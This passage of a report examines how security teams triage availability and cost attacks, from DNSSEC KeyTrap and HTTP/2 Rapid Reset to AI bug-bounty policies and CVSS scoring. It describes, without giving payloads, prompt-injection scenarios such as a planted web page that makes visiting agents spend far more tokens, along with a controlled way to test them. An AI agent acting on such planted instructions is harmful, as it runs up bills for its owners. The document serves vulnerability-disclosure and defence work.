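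Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail*, tested this with 582 keys and 340 signatures. That makes 197,880 checks, which should take around three minutes at about a thousandth of a second each. Three of the six programs tested stalled for about that long after one request. Unbound retried five times and stalled for 17 minutes. BIND 9, which also had an inefficient way of choosing the next key, stalled for more than 16 hours. Knot accepted only 126 keys and stalled for less than a minute.

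The attacker needed little traffic to keep the outage going. In one test, 13 requests every 90 seconds kept a resolver from answering almost anyone for two hours. At the time, about 31% of web users relied on resolvers that checked these signatures.

The researchers told the industry about the flaw on 2 November 2023, and 31 people from software vendors, large operators and the internet's standards body joined a closed group to work on fixes. SIDN, the registry for Dutch internet names, wrote in *Until recently, all DNS software and services were apparently vulnerable* that the flaw was too serious to publish before there was a fix. The group kept it private for more than three months. The researchers published their account, *KeyTrap algorithmic complexity attacks exploit fundamental design flaw in DNSSEC* (APNIC, 2024), on 19 February.

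They needed the time because the first patches didn't work. Akamai limited each lookup to 32 failed checks, but the researchers got around that by spreading the work over more lookups. BIND's developers then allowed no failures at all, but a variant that made the resolver do other calculations still blocked more than 72% of ordinary requests. Akamai's next patch limited the number of similar keys, but a reply full of valid signatures got past it because none of the checks failed. Akamai finally limited successful checks too, and its resolver stopped losing ordinary requests. In *Rate Limits in BIND 9 Effective vs. DNSBomb Vulnerability*, ISC, which maintains BIND, thanks the researchers for helping to test fixes.

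Even the final patches only reduced the harm. One hostile request to a patched copy of Unbound could still displace eight ordinary ones, and Heftrig and colleagues think a complete solution would require changes to the standard. But the update was plainly worthwhile, because one hostile request could previously displace about two million ordinary ones.

The limits also affected almost no honest users. Among the million most popular domains, the researchers found only two with keys similar enough to confuse a resolver, and neither had more than two such keys, which is within the limit of four. Limits on AI output are harder to set because some customers need tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

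People in the industry had worried about similar keys since at least 2019, and a student had tried to build an attack from them, but vendors didn't issue patches until Heftrig and colleagues demonstrated a practical attack. A report is much stronger if the finder can demonstrate the effect instead of only explaining why it should happen.

In August 2023, attackers began exploiting a flaw called Rapid Reset in HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers use to request pages from websites. They made huge numbers of requests and immediately cancelled them. *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset Zero-Day Vulnerability* (The Hacker News, 2023) reports peaks of 398 million requests a second against Google, 201 million against Cloudflare and 155 million against Amazon. The three companies kept the method private until 10 October, when they and others published together. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, told organisations in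 *HTTP/2 Rapid Reset Vulnerability, CVE-2023-44487* (2023) to install patches as they became available and to consider changing their settings in the meantime.

Secrecy helped the companies inside the group more than those outside it. Coopersmith (2023), in *CVE-2023-44487*, sent the details to an open-source security mailing list on the day of publication, after seeing news articles but no notice on the list. Many small projects use HTTP/2, and some of their maintainers may have learned of the problem at the same time as new attackers did.

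### Testing without causing an outage

Many bug bounty programmes forbid denial-of-service (DoS) tests on live systems, mainly because a successful test disrupts other users just as an attack would. By contrast, someone who finds a way to read private data can prove it using only two accounts of their own. Vendors also learn very little from a successful flood, since any service will fail under enough traffic.

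Finders can often avoid the problem by testing a private copy. Heftrig and colleagues ran their evaluations locally and didn't try KeyTrap on any public resolver. In one case, an operator set up a separate instance for them to attack. The researchers also built a test environment that developers could use to check each new patch. Django wants finders to send a small project that its team can run in private.

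This doesn't work for most commercial AI models because outsiders can't get a copy. An AI developer that wants evidence of the effect on other customers will have to run the test itself or lend the finder an isolated server, as the DNS operator did.

### The dispute over slow patterns

A *regular expression*, or regex, is a pattern that a program uses to search or check text, for example to test whether an email address is valid. Some programs try one way of matching the text and, if it fails, back up and try another. With a badly chosen pattern and a carefully chosen text, the number of attempts can grow exponentially with the text's length. This problem is called *regular expression denial of service*, or ReDoS.

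Slow regular expressions can cause real harm, but documented cases are few. *SoK*, a research review by Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues (2024), found only two major outages, at Stack Overflow in 2016 and Cloudflare in 2019, compared with about 400 CVEs since 2014. The count has kept growing, and by July 2026 GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listed 908 vulnerabilities of this type, although that database also includes advisories from outside the CVE system.

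Critics say that most of these reports waste maintainers' time. One called them "indistinguishable from malicious noise." Others blame misaligned incentives, presumably because the finder gets credit for a CVE while other people must fix the code and install the update. Maintainers have formally disputed at least three such CVEs. A company that uses hundreds of free software libraries may receive an alert for each flaw in them, even if no stranger can send text to the slow pattern.

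Research on the subject has had a similar weakness. Bhuiyan and colleagues reviewed 34 papers and found no agreed definition of a ReDoS vulnerability. One paper set the threshold at 100,000 processor instructions and another at 100 million. Others used a delay of anywhere from one to 100 seconds. Most of the papers didn't simulate an attack on a realistic server handling other people's requests. When Bhuiyan and colleagues did so for ten known flaws, the official severity scores often seemed arbitrary, and ordinary limits on request size made some of the attacks much weaker.

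People who defend these reports don't usually claim that every one is urgent. GitHub's *What is ReDoS, and how do you fix it?* says that a few are very serious, particularly when a stranger can use them to stop a server, but that most are closer to "annoying." It attributes the problem more to the matching software than to the developers who write the patterns. *Freezing the Web* (Staicu and Pradel, 2018) had already examined the more dangerous case, where the pattern runs on a web server.

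Some maintainers take the flaws seriously too. Nokogiri, a Ruby library for reading web pages, contained a pattern that could become very slow when detecting a page's text encoding. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* records that the maintainers themselves rated the flaw High, at 7.5 out of 10. Rapid Reset received the same score, even though it had produced record-breaking attacks on three of the largest internet companies and the Nokogiri flaw was a slow pattern in a single library.

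The critics have the better case about the volume of reports, since two outages from about 400 CVEs is a very low rate. Still, a slow pattern that strangers can reach on a default installation deserves a private report and a prompt fix. If only the program's own developer can trigger it, a public bug report is enough.

Prompt attacks could easily produce the same dispute. Generating many prompts that make a model write a long answer is simple, and each could become a separate report with an impressive multiplier. A token count alone would not settle the dispute, just as a count of processor instructions did not settle it for ReDoS.

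ReDoS also suggests that fixing shared software is a better use of developers' time than fixing each case separately. Microsoft, Google and others changed the matching software in widely used programming languages, which protected many programs whose developers had never heard of the problem. According to Bhuiyan and colleagues, the changes don't stop every attack, but they make many older findings irrelevant to most developers.

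### An unexpected bill from Amazon

The closest precedent for Report B is a 2024 incident on Amazon S3 that did not involve a slow server. S3 is a storage service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), where customers keep files in containers called buckets. A software engineer named Maciej Pocwierz created an empty bucket and happened to give it the name that a popular open-source tool used as a placeholder, so copies of the tool all over the internet tried to save files in it.

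S3 rejected the requests because the senders had no permission, but still charged Pocwierz for them. Willison (2024), a software developer who publicised the case, reports 100 million requests in one day at $5 per million, which would come to $500. The Stack gives the day's bill as $1,300, so other requests or charges must account for the rest. Nobody had attacked Pocwierz, but an attacker could have done this deliberately to anyone whose bucket name they knew. According to The Stack, an engineer's quick search of public code turned up more than 63,000 bucket names in one AWS region.

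The charges followed AWS's published rules. An answer to Mim's *Is there any charge for 403 requests over S3 bucket?*, on AWS's help forum, explains that bucket owners paid for most requests that failed because of the sender, including those made without permission, but not for requests that failed because of AWS. A setting that makes requesters pay for downloads didn't help, because AWS couldn't bill a requester it hadn't identified.

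AWS first told Pocwierz that this was "expected behavior," according to ITPro's *AWS patches S3 storage flaw that racked up huge bill for customer*. But it cancelled the bill as an exception. After the story spread, Jeff Barr of AWS publicly agreed that customers shouldn't pay for unauthorised requests they didn't initiate.

The company then changed the billing rule. On 13 May, AWS promised in *Amazon S3 will no longer charge for several HTTP error codes* (2024) that owners would pay nothing for access-denied requests from outside their own account or organisation. By 19 August, the change covered every region and every way of calling the service, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 no longer charges for several HTTP error codes* (2024). Customers didn't have to install or change anything.

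S3 still wasted work receiving and rejecting each request, but the change moved the cost to AWS, which is better able to block the traffic and now has a financial reason to do so. It also protected every customer at once, whereas refunds would have helped only those who noticed the charge and complained.

### What decided the treatment

Attacker effort mattered in all these cases, but it doesn't explain why they were handled differently. KeyTrap needed only one packet and led to months of secret work. ReDoS can need only one piece of text, yet it often leads to an argument about whether there is a flaw at all. Rapid Reset took an enormous amount of traffic and still received urgent attention because the attacks were already happening.

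The number of people at risk explains more about how these flaws are handled. KeyTrap could cut off everyone who used a resolver, and every major vendor's software was vulnerable. With many ReDoS reports, it isn't clear that anyone is at risk. In the S3 case, AWS treated one customer's bill as an individual complaint and changed its billing rule only after it became obvious that other customers faced the same risk. An AI developer should therefore want to know early whether a prompt affects only the person who typed it.

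Persistence is harder to judge when an attack costs its victims money. Rapid Reset stopped doing damage when the attackers stopped sending requests, so it was temporary in Microsoft's sense. The requests to Pocwierz's bucket were also temporary, but the charges would have remained if AWS hadn't cancelled them. A planted web page that runs up bills has a lasting effect on its victims, even if every agent recovers as soon as it leaves the page.

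The kind of fix also affects how useful secrecy is. The DNS vendors needed time to write and test patches before attackers learned how to carry out the attack. AWS had no patch for customers to install, and public discussion of the problem probably made the company act sooner. Report C could resemble either case, depending on whether the AI developer can add a limit in an afternoon or has to change how its servers share work.

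The attack in Report B would be easy to carry out and could leave many strangers with bills, so by most of these standards it deserves attention. But AWS's remedy would be hard to apply to it. AWS could identify the unwanted requests because S3 had already rejected them. In Report B, the customer's own agent makes every request, with permission, as part of a job the customer asked for. To waive the charge, the AI developer would first have to work out which of the 100,000 tokens the job needed and which the web page had added.

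## Do AI developers accept such reports?

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, studied how 264 companies that sell AI products receive reports of flaws. They found no public channel at 96 of them (36%), not even an email address for security problems. 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that offer their own large models, about half mentioned AI and only 8% had no channel.

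Piao and colleagues also counted how many policies accept each kind of AI flaw. The counts are small because most companies take no position on most flaws.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
| Resource consumption | 1 | 1 |

Among companies that mention these attacks, 71% accept reports of prompt injections and 27% accept reports of jailbreaks. But only ten of the 264 companies, less than 4%, accept prompt injection reports.

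Only two policies mentioned resource consumption, the category closest to an availability attack. Piao and colleagues group it with flaws that companies define by the security goal that fails, such as keeping data private. They count jailbreaks and prompt injections separately, by technique. A prompt that wastes computing could therefore count as resource consumption, a jailbreak or a prompt injection, depending on how a company words its policy. The count probably excludes general bans on DoS reports, because Piao and colleagues coded only passages about AI.

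A company that says nothing about AI may still accept a report. The study found 115 such companies, and 49 of them use an outside bounty platform. Two of these platforms, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, have added OWASP's list of AI risks to their submission categories. That list includes unbounded consumption, so a finder can choose a fitting category but still not know whether the company wants the report. The code editor Cursor had no AI rules in its policy, yet its developers fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code on a user's machine. Any security team would recognise that as serious, but a report about a larger bill might not be accepted as readily.

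The study's data end in August 2025. Google and OpenAI have both opened new programmes since then.

### Google

Google gave AI flaws their own reward programme in 2025, having previously handled them in its programme for abuse, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* explains that the new programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and *alignment issues* (a model behaving in ways its developer didn't intend). It accepts reports of attacks that change a victim's account, leak private data or cause persistent DoS. Many data leaks from AI products start with a prompt injection, so Google presumably pays for the effect of an injection but not for the injection alone.

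The highest reward is $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini app. The lowest is $100, according to VPNHub, for DoS that affects other users of a standard product. AI Studio, where programmers try out Google's models, counts as a standard product. Google bars volumetric tests, which flood a service with traffic.

For an availability report, the effect must therefore reach other users and persist. Report A, in which a user makes their own session run to its limit, meets neither condition. Report B, in which a web page makes other people's agents use 20 times the usual tokens, reaches other users, but their agents keep working. The finder would have a better case if the extra tokens used up a victim's allowance and locked them out for the rest of the month. In Report C, short prompts slow a shared service, but the slowdown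 ends when the attacker stops. It would be temporary by Microsoft's definition for Windows servers, and Google may well see it the same way.

Google's older rules for abuse suit Report B much better. The *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as of March 2025, define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage to a user or platform when used in an unexpected way. According to the rules, Google should often protect such a feature against exploitation at scale rather than disable it. An agent that reads web pages is a useful feature of this kind. SecurityWeek's list of effects that the AI programme accepts doesn't include a victim's bill.

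### Microsoft

Microsoft assesses what a model writes separately from how quickly it responds. In its severity table for AI systems, it rates a prompt injection Critical if the attack steals another user's data, or takes privileged actions on their behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating is Important. If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft calls the attack a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately, under its principles for responsible AI.

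The table has no row for cost or availability, but Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* explains that flaws that make a model respond slowly belong in the company's existing DoS category. Report C therefore falls into that category, although Microsoft decides most DoS cases for online services individually. Report A is out of scope because Microsoft excludes manipulated responses that affect only the attacker.

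Microsoft might accept or reject Report B. It says in the same post that injecting irrelevant information is not a vulnerability, but injecting an instruction that makes the model perform a completely different task is. Suppose the page in Report B contains a long puzzle, and the agent solves it before finishing its real job. Triagers could disagree about whether the puzzle is irrelevant information or a different task. Even if Microsoft accepted it as a vulnerability, the severity would depend on the consequences, and the table doesn't cover a bill for extra compute.

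Microsoft's bounties cover less than its severity rules. For its Copilot assistant, Microsoft prohibits "any kind of Denial of Service testing" and automated tests that generate a lot of traffic. For the version in its office software, it lists DoS issues as ineligible, along with injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. It also excludes flaws in agents that users have built insecurely. Microsoft could reject Report B on this ground if the victim had built an agent with no limit on its steps.

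A finder can still send a DoS report to Microsoft, which says it reviews every submission. However, the finder probably won't be paid and can't test a live Copilot service to strengthen the report.

### OpenAI

OpenAI runs two public bounties. As of November 2025, its security bounty excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they had a further security effect that staff could verify directly. OpenAI asks people to report jailbreaks and other problems with a model's behaviour through a separate form, and normally doesn't reward those reports.

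In March, OpenAI (2026) announced a safety bounty for risks that don't count as ordinary security flaws. It covers planted text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers other potentially harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the finder can point to "plausible and material harm." Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may also pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and can be fixed in discrete steps.

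This is the most promising programme for Report B. Losing $40,000 is material harm, and a limit on the number of steps would be a discrete fix. But OpenAI doesn't say whether an agent that only spends too much has performed a harmful action, so its staff could reject the report without breaking their own rules.

Report C would fit the security bounty better, since the slowdown affects a service and not the content of an answer. The slowdown may be hard to prove, because OpenAI requires a verifiable effect but forbids testers to disrupt its systems. If the attack depends on opening many accounts to get around usage limits, the finder could instead report that workaround to OpenAI's safety bounty, which covers ways to bypass automation controls and account restrictions. A finder can demonstrate such a bypass without slowing the service.

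OpenAI says its safety and security teams may pass reports to each other, so a report sent to the wrong programme has a reasonable chance of reaching the right people. However, neither team has promised to accept a report that both consider outside their scope.

### Anthropic, xAI and 0DIN

Anthropic runs its programmes on HackerOne. Piao and colleagues count it among the nine companies that most actively encourage AI reports, and quote its invitation to report any safety concern about its Claude models. Its safety bounty has focused on universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects. A prompt that only makes Claude write too much doesn't get past those safeguards, so it doesn't clearly qualify for the bounty. The general invitation is broad enough to include Reports A and B, but a finder can't tell from it how Anthropic would treat them. Report C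 looks more like an ordinary security issue.

0DIN, a bounty program run by Mozilla, pays for reports of flaws in other companies' AI products, but it has no category for wasted computing on any model. It covers models including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.2. It pays $500 to $1,000 for jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards, and $15,000 for extracting a model's internal parameters. For Grok, it excludes jailbreaks about illegal drugs and copyright.

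For agents and other applications, 0DIN's *Program Scope* requires an unauthorised *read*, *write* or *execute*, meaning that the attacker sees data, changes data or runs commands without permission. Attacks that affect only a model's output are judged under the model categories instead. Report B might still qualify in two ways. One model category, worth $5,000, covers harmful or misleading material in the data a model consumes. Execute violations also include network requests to systems the attacker controls, so a page that makes an agent call the attacker's server hundreds of times might count. Both readings are generous, and 0DIN could reasonably reject them.

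### Where the three reports would land

The table applies these rules to the three reports. The companies haven't ruled on such cases in public, so the entries are informed guesses.

| Programme | Report A: own session | Report B: planted page | Report C: shared slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI programme | Excluded | Excluded, unless victims lose access | Accepted only if the effect persists |
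| Microsoft | Not in scope | Probably a content issue | DoS, but no Copilot bounty |
| OpenAI | Feedback form | Safety bounty, if a bill counts as harm | Security bounty, if the finder can prove it safely |
| 0DIN | No category | Possible, on a generous reading | No category |

Report B is the most likely to end up with no team responsible for it. A safety team looks for harmful output, but the answer here is correct. A security team looks for stolen data or forbidden actions, but the agent only did more of what its owner allowed. The damage appears on an invoice, and the staff who understand invoices don't usually read vulnerability reports.

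How a finder describes a flaw could affect how a company handles it. Piao and colleagues found that companies accept AI flaws most readily when their policies define the flaws by the security goal they violate. A report titled "a web page can spend other customers' money" is therefore likely to do better than one titled "prompt injection causes overthinking." This is only a sensible guess, because the study examined written policies rather than the outcomes of individual reports.

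### Why developers exclude them

Piao and colleagues recorded the reasons companies gave for excluding AI flaws. Eight said there was too little demonstrable impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, five that they couldn't reproduce such problems reliably, four that the risk was low, and two that they couldn't patch them. Google and OpenAI have explained their reasoning at more length, but most of it concerns jailbreaks, and it applies unevenly to availability attacks.

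**The effect stays in the user's own session.** Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a review of its first year of accepting AI reports, gives this as one of three reasons for rejecting reports. It is a good reason to reject Report A, but it doesn't apply to Report B, where the victims are strangers, or to Report C, where everyone in the queue is affected.

Google also says that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks and that it is hard to decide when two of them are duplicates. This matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. Prompts that produce long answers have the same problem, but a fairly simple test can sort them. If the same limit or server change would stop two prompts, a triager can treat them as duplicates, however different their wording. A thousand puzzles that exploit a missing step limit would then count as one flaw.

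OpenAI says that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", because they often need substantial research. This argument is weaker for availability attacks than for jailbreaks. Teaching a model never to explain something dangerous is a research problem, but stopping an agent after 50 steps is a discrete fix that takes a few lines of code, although the limit may inconvenience some customers. Piao and colleagues find it worrying that companies sell products they admit they can't fix directly. They also describe a more hopeful view, which they attribute to Anthropic, that safeguards will improve if people keep testing them.

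The risk of causing an outage is the best reason to restrict tests on live services, but it doesn't justify refusing reports. Someone who discovers by accident that a short prompt makes a model run for ten minutes has already done the test. If the developer won't accept the report, it learns about the problem later, perhaps through an attack.

**Staff can't reproduce the effect.** The same prompt can produce different answers, and Google's staff say they can't always tell whether a report is wrong or the behaviour happens once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, they would have a 37% chance of seeing nothing in 100 attempts. If an attack works half the time, which is OpenAI's threshold, staff would have only a 3% chance of missing it in five attempts. A threshold is therefore a fair way to save triagers' time, although an attack that works once in a hundred visits could still be expensive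 on a page that agents visit a million times.

Researchers have mainly asked Google to "do more" by including jailbreaks and widening its scope generally. Google said it would give some researchers grants to study excluded flaws, partly to work out how to measure their impact and recognise duplicates. In the programme's first year, Google received more than 140 AI reports, and about one in six led to a product change, roughly the same rate as in its other programmes. This suggests that AI reports within the scope were no less useful than ordinary ones, but we can infer little from it about the reports Google excluded.

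Google later said that a reward programme was the wrong format for content issues and asked people to report them through the buttons inside its products, with details of the model and context. This is a reasonable alternative for a jailbreak, but it could fail for Report B, because staff who review objectionable answers will find nothing wrong with the answer they are shown.

### Showing harm without causing it

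Someone who reports an attack has to convince the reviewer that it would harm other people, without harming any of them during testing. Legal protection for testers has improved. Among the policies that mention AI, 67% included some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. OpenAI extends this protection to research on model behaviour, though it doesn't normally pay for such research. But testers are protected only if they follow the rules, which require them to use only their own accounts and avoid disrupting systems.

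For Report A, one account and a few transcripts are enough, with the billed tokens for the prompt and for a comparable ordinary question.

Report B needs a proper comparison, which a finder can do cheaply:

1. Put the hostile text on a page that only the finder's own agent can reach. If the page is public, other people's agents may read it and run up real bills.
2. Set a spending limit on the account and a limit on each run.
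3. Give the agent the same job about 20 times with the hostile text, and 20 times with harmless text of the same length.
4. Record all billed tokens, the number of steps, whether the job succeeded, and the exact model and settings.

At Fable 5.2's price, 20 attacks of 100,000 output tokens each and 20 normal runs of 5,000 each would cost $84. A finder who stopped each run at 25,000 tokens would spend at most $24 and could still show a fivefold increase in token use.

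A few runs give only a rough estimate of how often an attack works. If it works in three runs out of five, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 88%, so the finder hasn't shown that it meets OpenAI's threshold of one half. If it works in 15 out of 20, the plausible range is 53% to 89%, all of which is above the threshold.

To estimate how many agents would read the page, the developer can use its own traffic data, or the finder can use a website's existing visitor records. The finder shouldn't publish the page to find out.

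Report C is the hardest to demonstrate safely. A finder can measure answer lengths on commercial models with a few trial queries and run load tests only on private servers, as Li and colleagues did for *ThinkTrap*.

The finder can report the ratio of the compute used by one attack request to that used by an ordinary request. A large provider can then combine this ratio with its own traffic figures to judge the effect on its service.

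Under Microsoft's blanket ban, even a finder who sends Copilot one prompt to see whether it runs for ten minutes has arguably done "denial of service testing", although the effect on other customers would be negligible. A company could remove the doubt by stating how much testing it allows, for example 20 long requests a day from one account, run one at a time. Finders would then know when to stop, and the company's staff could ignore those requests in their logs.

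### What happened to actual reports

Few reports of availability attacks on AI have public histories, and none of the histories described here covers the whole process from the finder's first message to a confirmed fix by the vendor.

Li and colleagues sent their trial queries in June and July 2025. On 10 October, more than two months after the tests, they wrote to all the providers whose models they had tested, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, through the companies' official security channels. They did so after their paper's reviewers gave them guidance on disclosure, and they described the attack, its potential harm and ways to reduce it. Li and colleagues don't mention any replies. The companies may have answered privately or changed their limits without saying so, but other researchers can't learn from that.

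A better-documented case is a flaw in the software around ChatGPT, which the German security researcher Benjamin Flesch found in January 2025. SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT API vulnerability could enable large-scale DDoS attacks, security researcher warns* (2025) describes how one of OpenAI's web interfaces accepted a list of links and sent a crawler program to fetch each one. The interface didn't limit the number of links or check whether they all led to the same website, so one request could make OpenAI's servers send thousands of requests to a victim. Flesch had to use the same reporting channels as someone reporting a prompt attack on an AI service, although this wasn't one, because the flaw was in ordinary code and the victim was somebody else's website.

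Flesch's advisory appears in the AI Incident Database's *Report 4541* (2025). It gives the flaw a severity score of 8.6 out of 10, which Flesch calculated without the vendor, and lists the attempts to report it:

- OpenAI's security team didn't answer a report on Bugcrowd.
- The address in OpenAI's own security contact file replied that nobody used the mailbox any more.
- OpenAI's staff didn't answer messages that Flesch posted in its public code repositories.
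- OpenAI's privacy and support addresses sent replies that pointed to a help page, and Flesch believed an AI had written them.
- Microsoft, whose cloud hosted the crawler, didn't answer emails, and closed a case that Flesch opened through its web form.
- HackerOne's staff closed a report meant for Cloudflare, which handled traffic to ChatGPT's website, and refused to forward it.

Flesch published the details by 10 January. BeyondMachines' *Flaw in ChatGPT API enables reflective DDoS attacks* (2025) notes that someone had commented on GitHub by 21 January that the flaw was fixed, and that neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had acknowledged it publicly. Qrator Labs' *How ChatGPT accidentally became a DDoS weapon* reports that OpenAI quietly disabled the interface later that month, after press coverage.

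The companies deserve only some of the blame. According to the advisory, Flesch found the flaw in January, so the companies had at most ten days before publication, although Qrator Labs says that Flesch waited weeks for a meaningful response. Ten days is a short time to investigate a report, especially just after the New Year holidays. The dead mailbox is much harder to excuse, since a security contact file exists only to tell people where to write.

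The usual objections to AI reports didn't apply here. The victims were third parties, the effect was easy to reproduce, and Flesch proposed fixing it by limiting the number of links, removing duplicates and slowing the requests down. If a report this conventional could get lost, one about an agent's unexplained bill could easily get lost too.

Piao and colleagues mention an older case in which researchers told several companies that their commercial language models were vulnerable to invisible changes to a text's encoding. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the problem at the time.

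### Too many reports

Developers have become more cautious about accepting new kinds of report because they already receive more reports than they can check. Django's volunteers are among those struggling with AI-written reports.

Daniel Stenberg, founder of the widely used file-transfer tool curl, ended its bug bounty in January 2026. In Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*, he says that more than 15% of reports used to describe real vulnerabilities, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025, while the number of reports doubled. Early in 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours, and none was valid. Some reporters evidently pasted his follow-up questions into an AI model and sent back its answers.

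Each false report took curl's volunteers between 30 minutes and three hours, according to Clubic's *L'IA menace le gagne-pain des chasseurs de failles*. If 15% of reports are valid, a team spends about 3 to 17 hours on false ones for every real flaw it finds. At 5%, that rises to between 10 and 57 hours. Only the most serious flaws are worth that much of a volunteer's time, and many availability flaws wouldn't be.

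Other programmes closed or tightened during 2026:

- HackerOne stopped taking submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012. Clubic reports that Node.js, software for running web servers, still accepts reports but no longer pays for them.
- GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.
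- Google reduced some rewards for its Android and Chrome software, although it expected to pay more in total, as Paganini, in *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, reports.
- On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products. In TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*, the company blames automated submissions and says that the vast majority were invalid.
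- Intel suspended its bounty too. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* says that experts suspect AI-written reports were the reason, but Intel hasn't confirmed this.

Google's pause doesn't cover its AI programme or reports about its open-source supply chain (the outside code and tools that go into its products). People can also report some flaws that affect its cloud products through another programme. Google had first asked for stronger proof, such as a reproduction in its own testing system or a fix that a project had already accepted, but the pause suggests that this didn't reduce the load enough.

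Real flaws are also adding to the workload. TechRadar reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March 2026 update and 966 in September, after it began using AI to look for them. Linux maintainers said they were overwhelmed by the number of flaws that AI tools were finding, according to Tom's Hardware. A triager with hundreds of real flaws to handle will start with those that let attackers take over a machine, so a report that an agent can waste $4 may wait a long time.

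Automatically generated prompt attacks could lead to many more reports. The prompts would all work, so a triager couldn't dismiss the reports as made up. Developers could handle this by requiring a comparison with normal use and evidence that someone other than the finder pays. Report A would fail the second requirement, so a triager could reject it within a minute without reproducing the attack.

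Private programmes reduce the number of reports more, since only invited people can submit them. But a company tends to invite people who have already found the kinds of flaw it rewards. The person who first notices a prompt attack in a company's monthly bill may be an accountant or an ordinary programmer with no record as a bug hunter. A simple public address for unpaid reports would still let that person report the attack. Piao and colleagues recommend at least this for the 96 companies that have no reporting channel.

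Unlike most of these programmes, OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026, and the midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* describes extra payments for high-quality reports and explains that a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate a bug and see its effects. Paying more for good evidence is a better response than closing a programme, provided that the company has the capacity to read the bad reports too. curl's volunteers lacked that capacity, while OpenAI has its own models to help reproduce flaws and test fixes.

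## How should such reports be ranked?

By December 2026, a triager could choose from five published methods for scoring a security flaw or a jailbreak. Report B, in which a planted web page makes strangers' agents use 20 times as many tokens as usual, fits these methods worst. It gets the lowest rating on two jailbreak scales. Its standard software score could be 0 out of 10 if the victims lose only money, or 7.1 if they also lose access.

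### The standard software score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. Its main part is the *base score*. According to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, this score covers traits of a flaw that stay the same everywhere and assumes the reasonable worst case for harm.

The triager first determines whether the attack works over a network, whether it needs unusual conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether another person has to do something. The triager then rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as None, Low or High. For availability, Low means the service slows down or cuts out at times, but the attacker can't shut legitimate users out completely. High means the attacker can shut them out completely, or a partial loss has serious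 direct consequences.

Each answer stands for a fixed number. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, combines them like this when the harm stays within the vulnerable system:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

The base score is the sum of the two, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero, the score is zero.

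For an easy attack over a network, AV (attack vector) is 0.85 and AC (attack complexity) is 0.77. PR (privileges required) is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account and 0.62 if they need an ordinary one. UI (user interaction) is 0.85 if nobody else has to act and 0.62 if someone does. C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. When only availability suffers, C and I are zero and the impact is 6.42 × A, where A is 0.56 for High and 0.22 for Low.

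| Attack that harms only availability | Exploitability | Impact | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No login, high impact | 3.887 | 3.595 | 7.5 | High |
| Login, high impact | 2.835 | 3.595 | 6.5 | Medium |
| Login, low impact | 2.835 | 1.412 | 4.3 | Medium |

The formula doesn't measure how many victims there are, how much traffic the attack takes or how long the effect lasts, so Rapid Reset got the same 7.5 as the slow pattern in Nokogiri. When the harm spreads to systems that someone else controls, a variant of the formula raises the 7.5 to 8.6. Benjamin Flesch gave the same score to the ChatGPT crawler flaw, whose victims were other people's websites.

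Report C, in which short prompts slow a shared service, scores 4.3 if the attacker can only slow the service and 6.5 if the attacker can stop it. The worst-case rule favours 6.5 because small private servers did fail in tests, even though the same prompts might barely affect a large provider. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, the database's analysts also assume the worst when a vendor withholds details. An AI developer that keeps its spare capacity secret could therefore receive a score that overstates the flaw's severity.

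Report A scores 0. A session that runs to the limit its developer set hasn't denied anyone the service.

### Why a large bill can score zero

No base metric measures financial cost. If the agents in Report B keep working but cost more to run, all three losses are rated None and the score is 0, whether the victims lose $40 or $40,000.

But suppose a victim has set a monthly spending cap. Once the page uses up the cap, the AI developer pauses the victim's access, and a triager can rate the loss of availability High. Someone else's agent has to visit the page, so UI is 0.62, and the score comes to 6.5. In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 requests a day, the score would be 6.5 with a $30,000 cap but 0 without one, even though the company would then lose $456,000 in a month.

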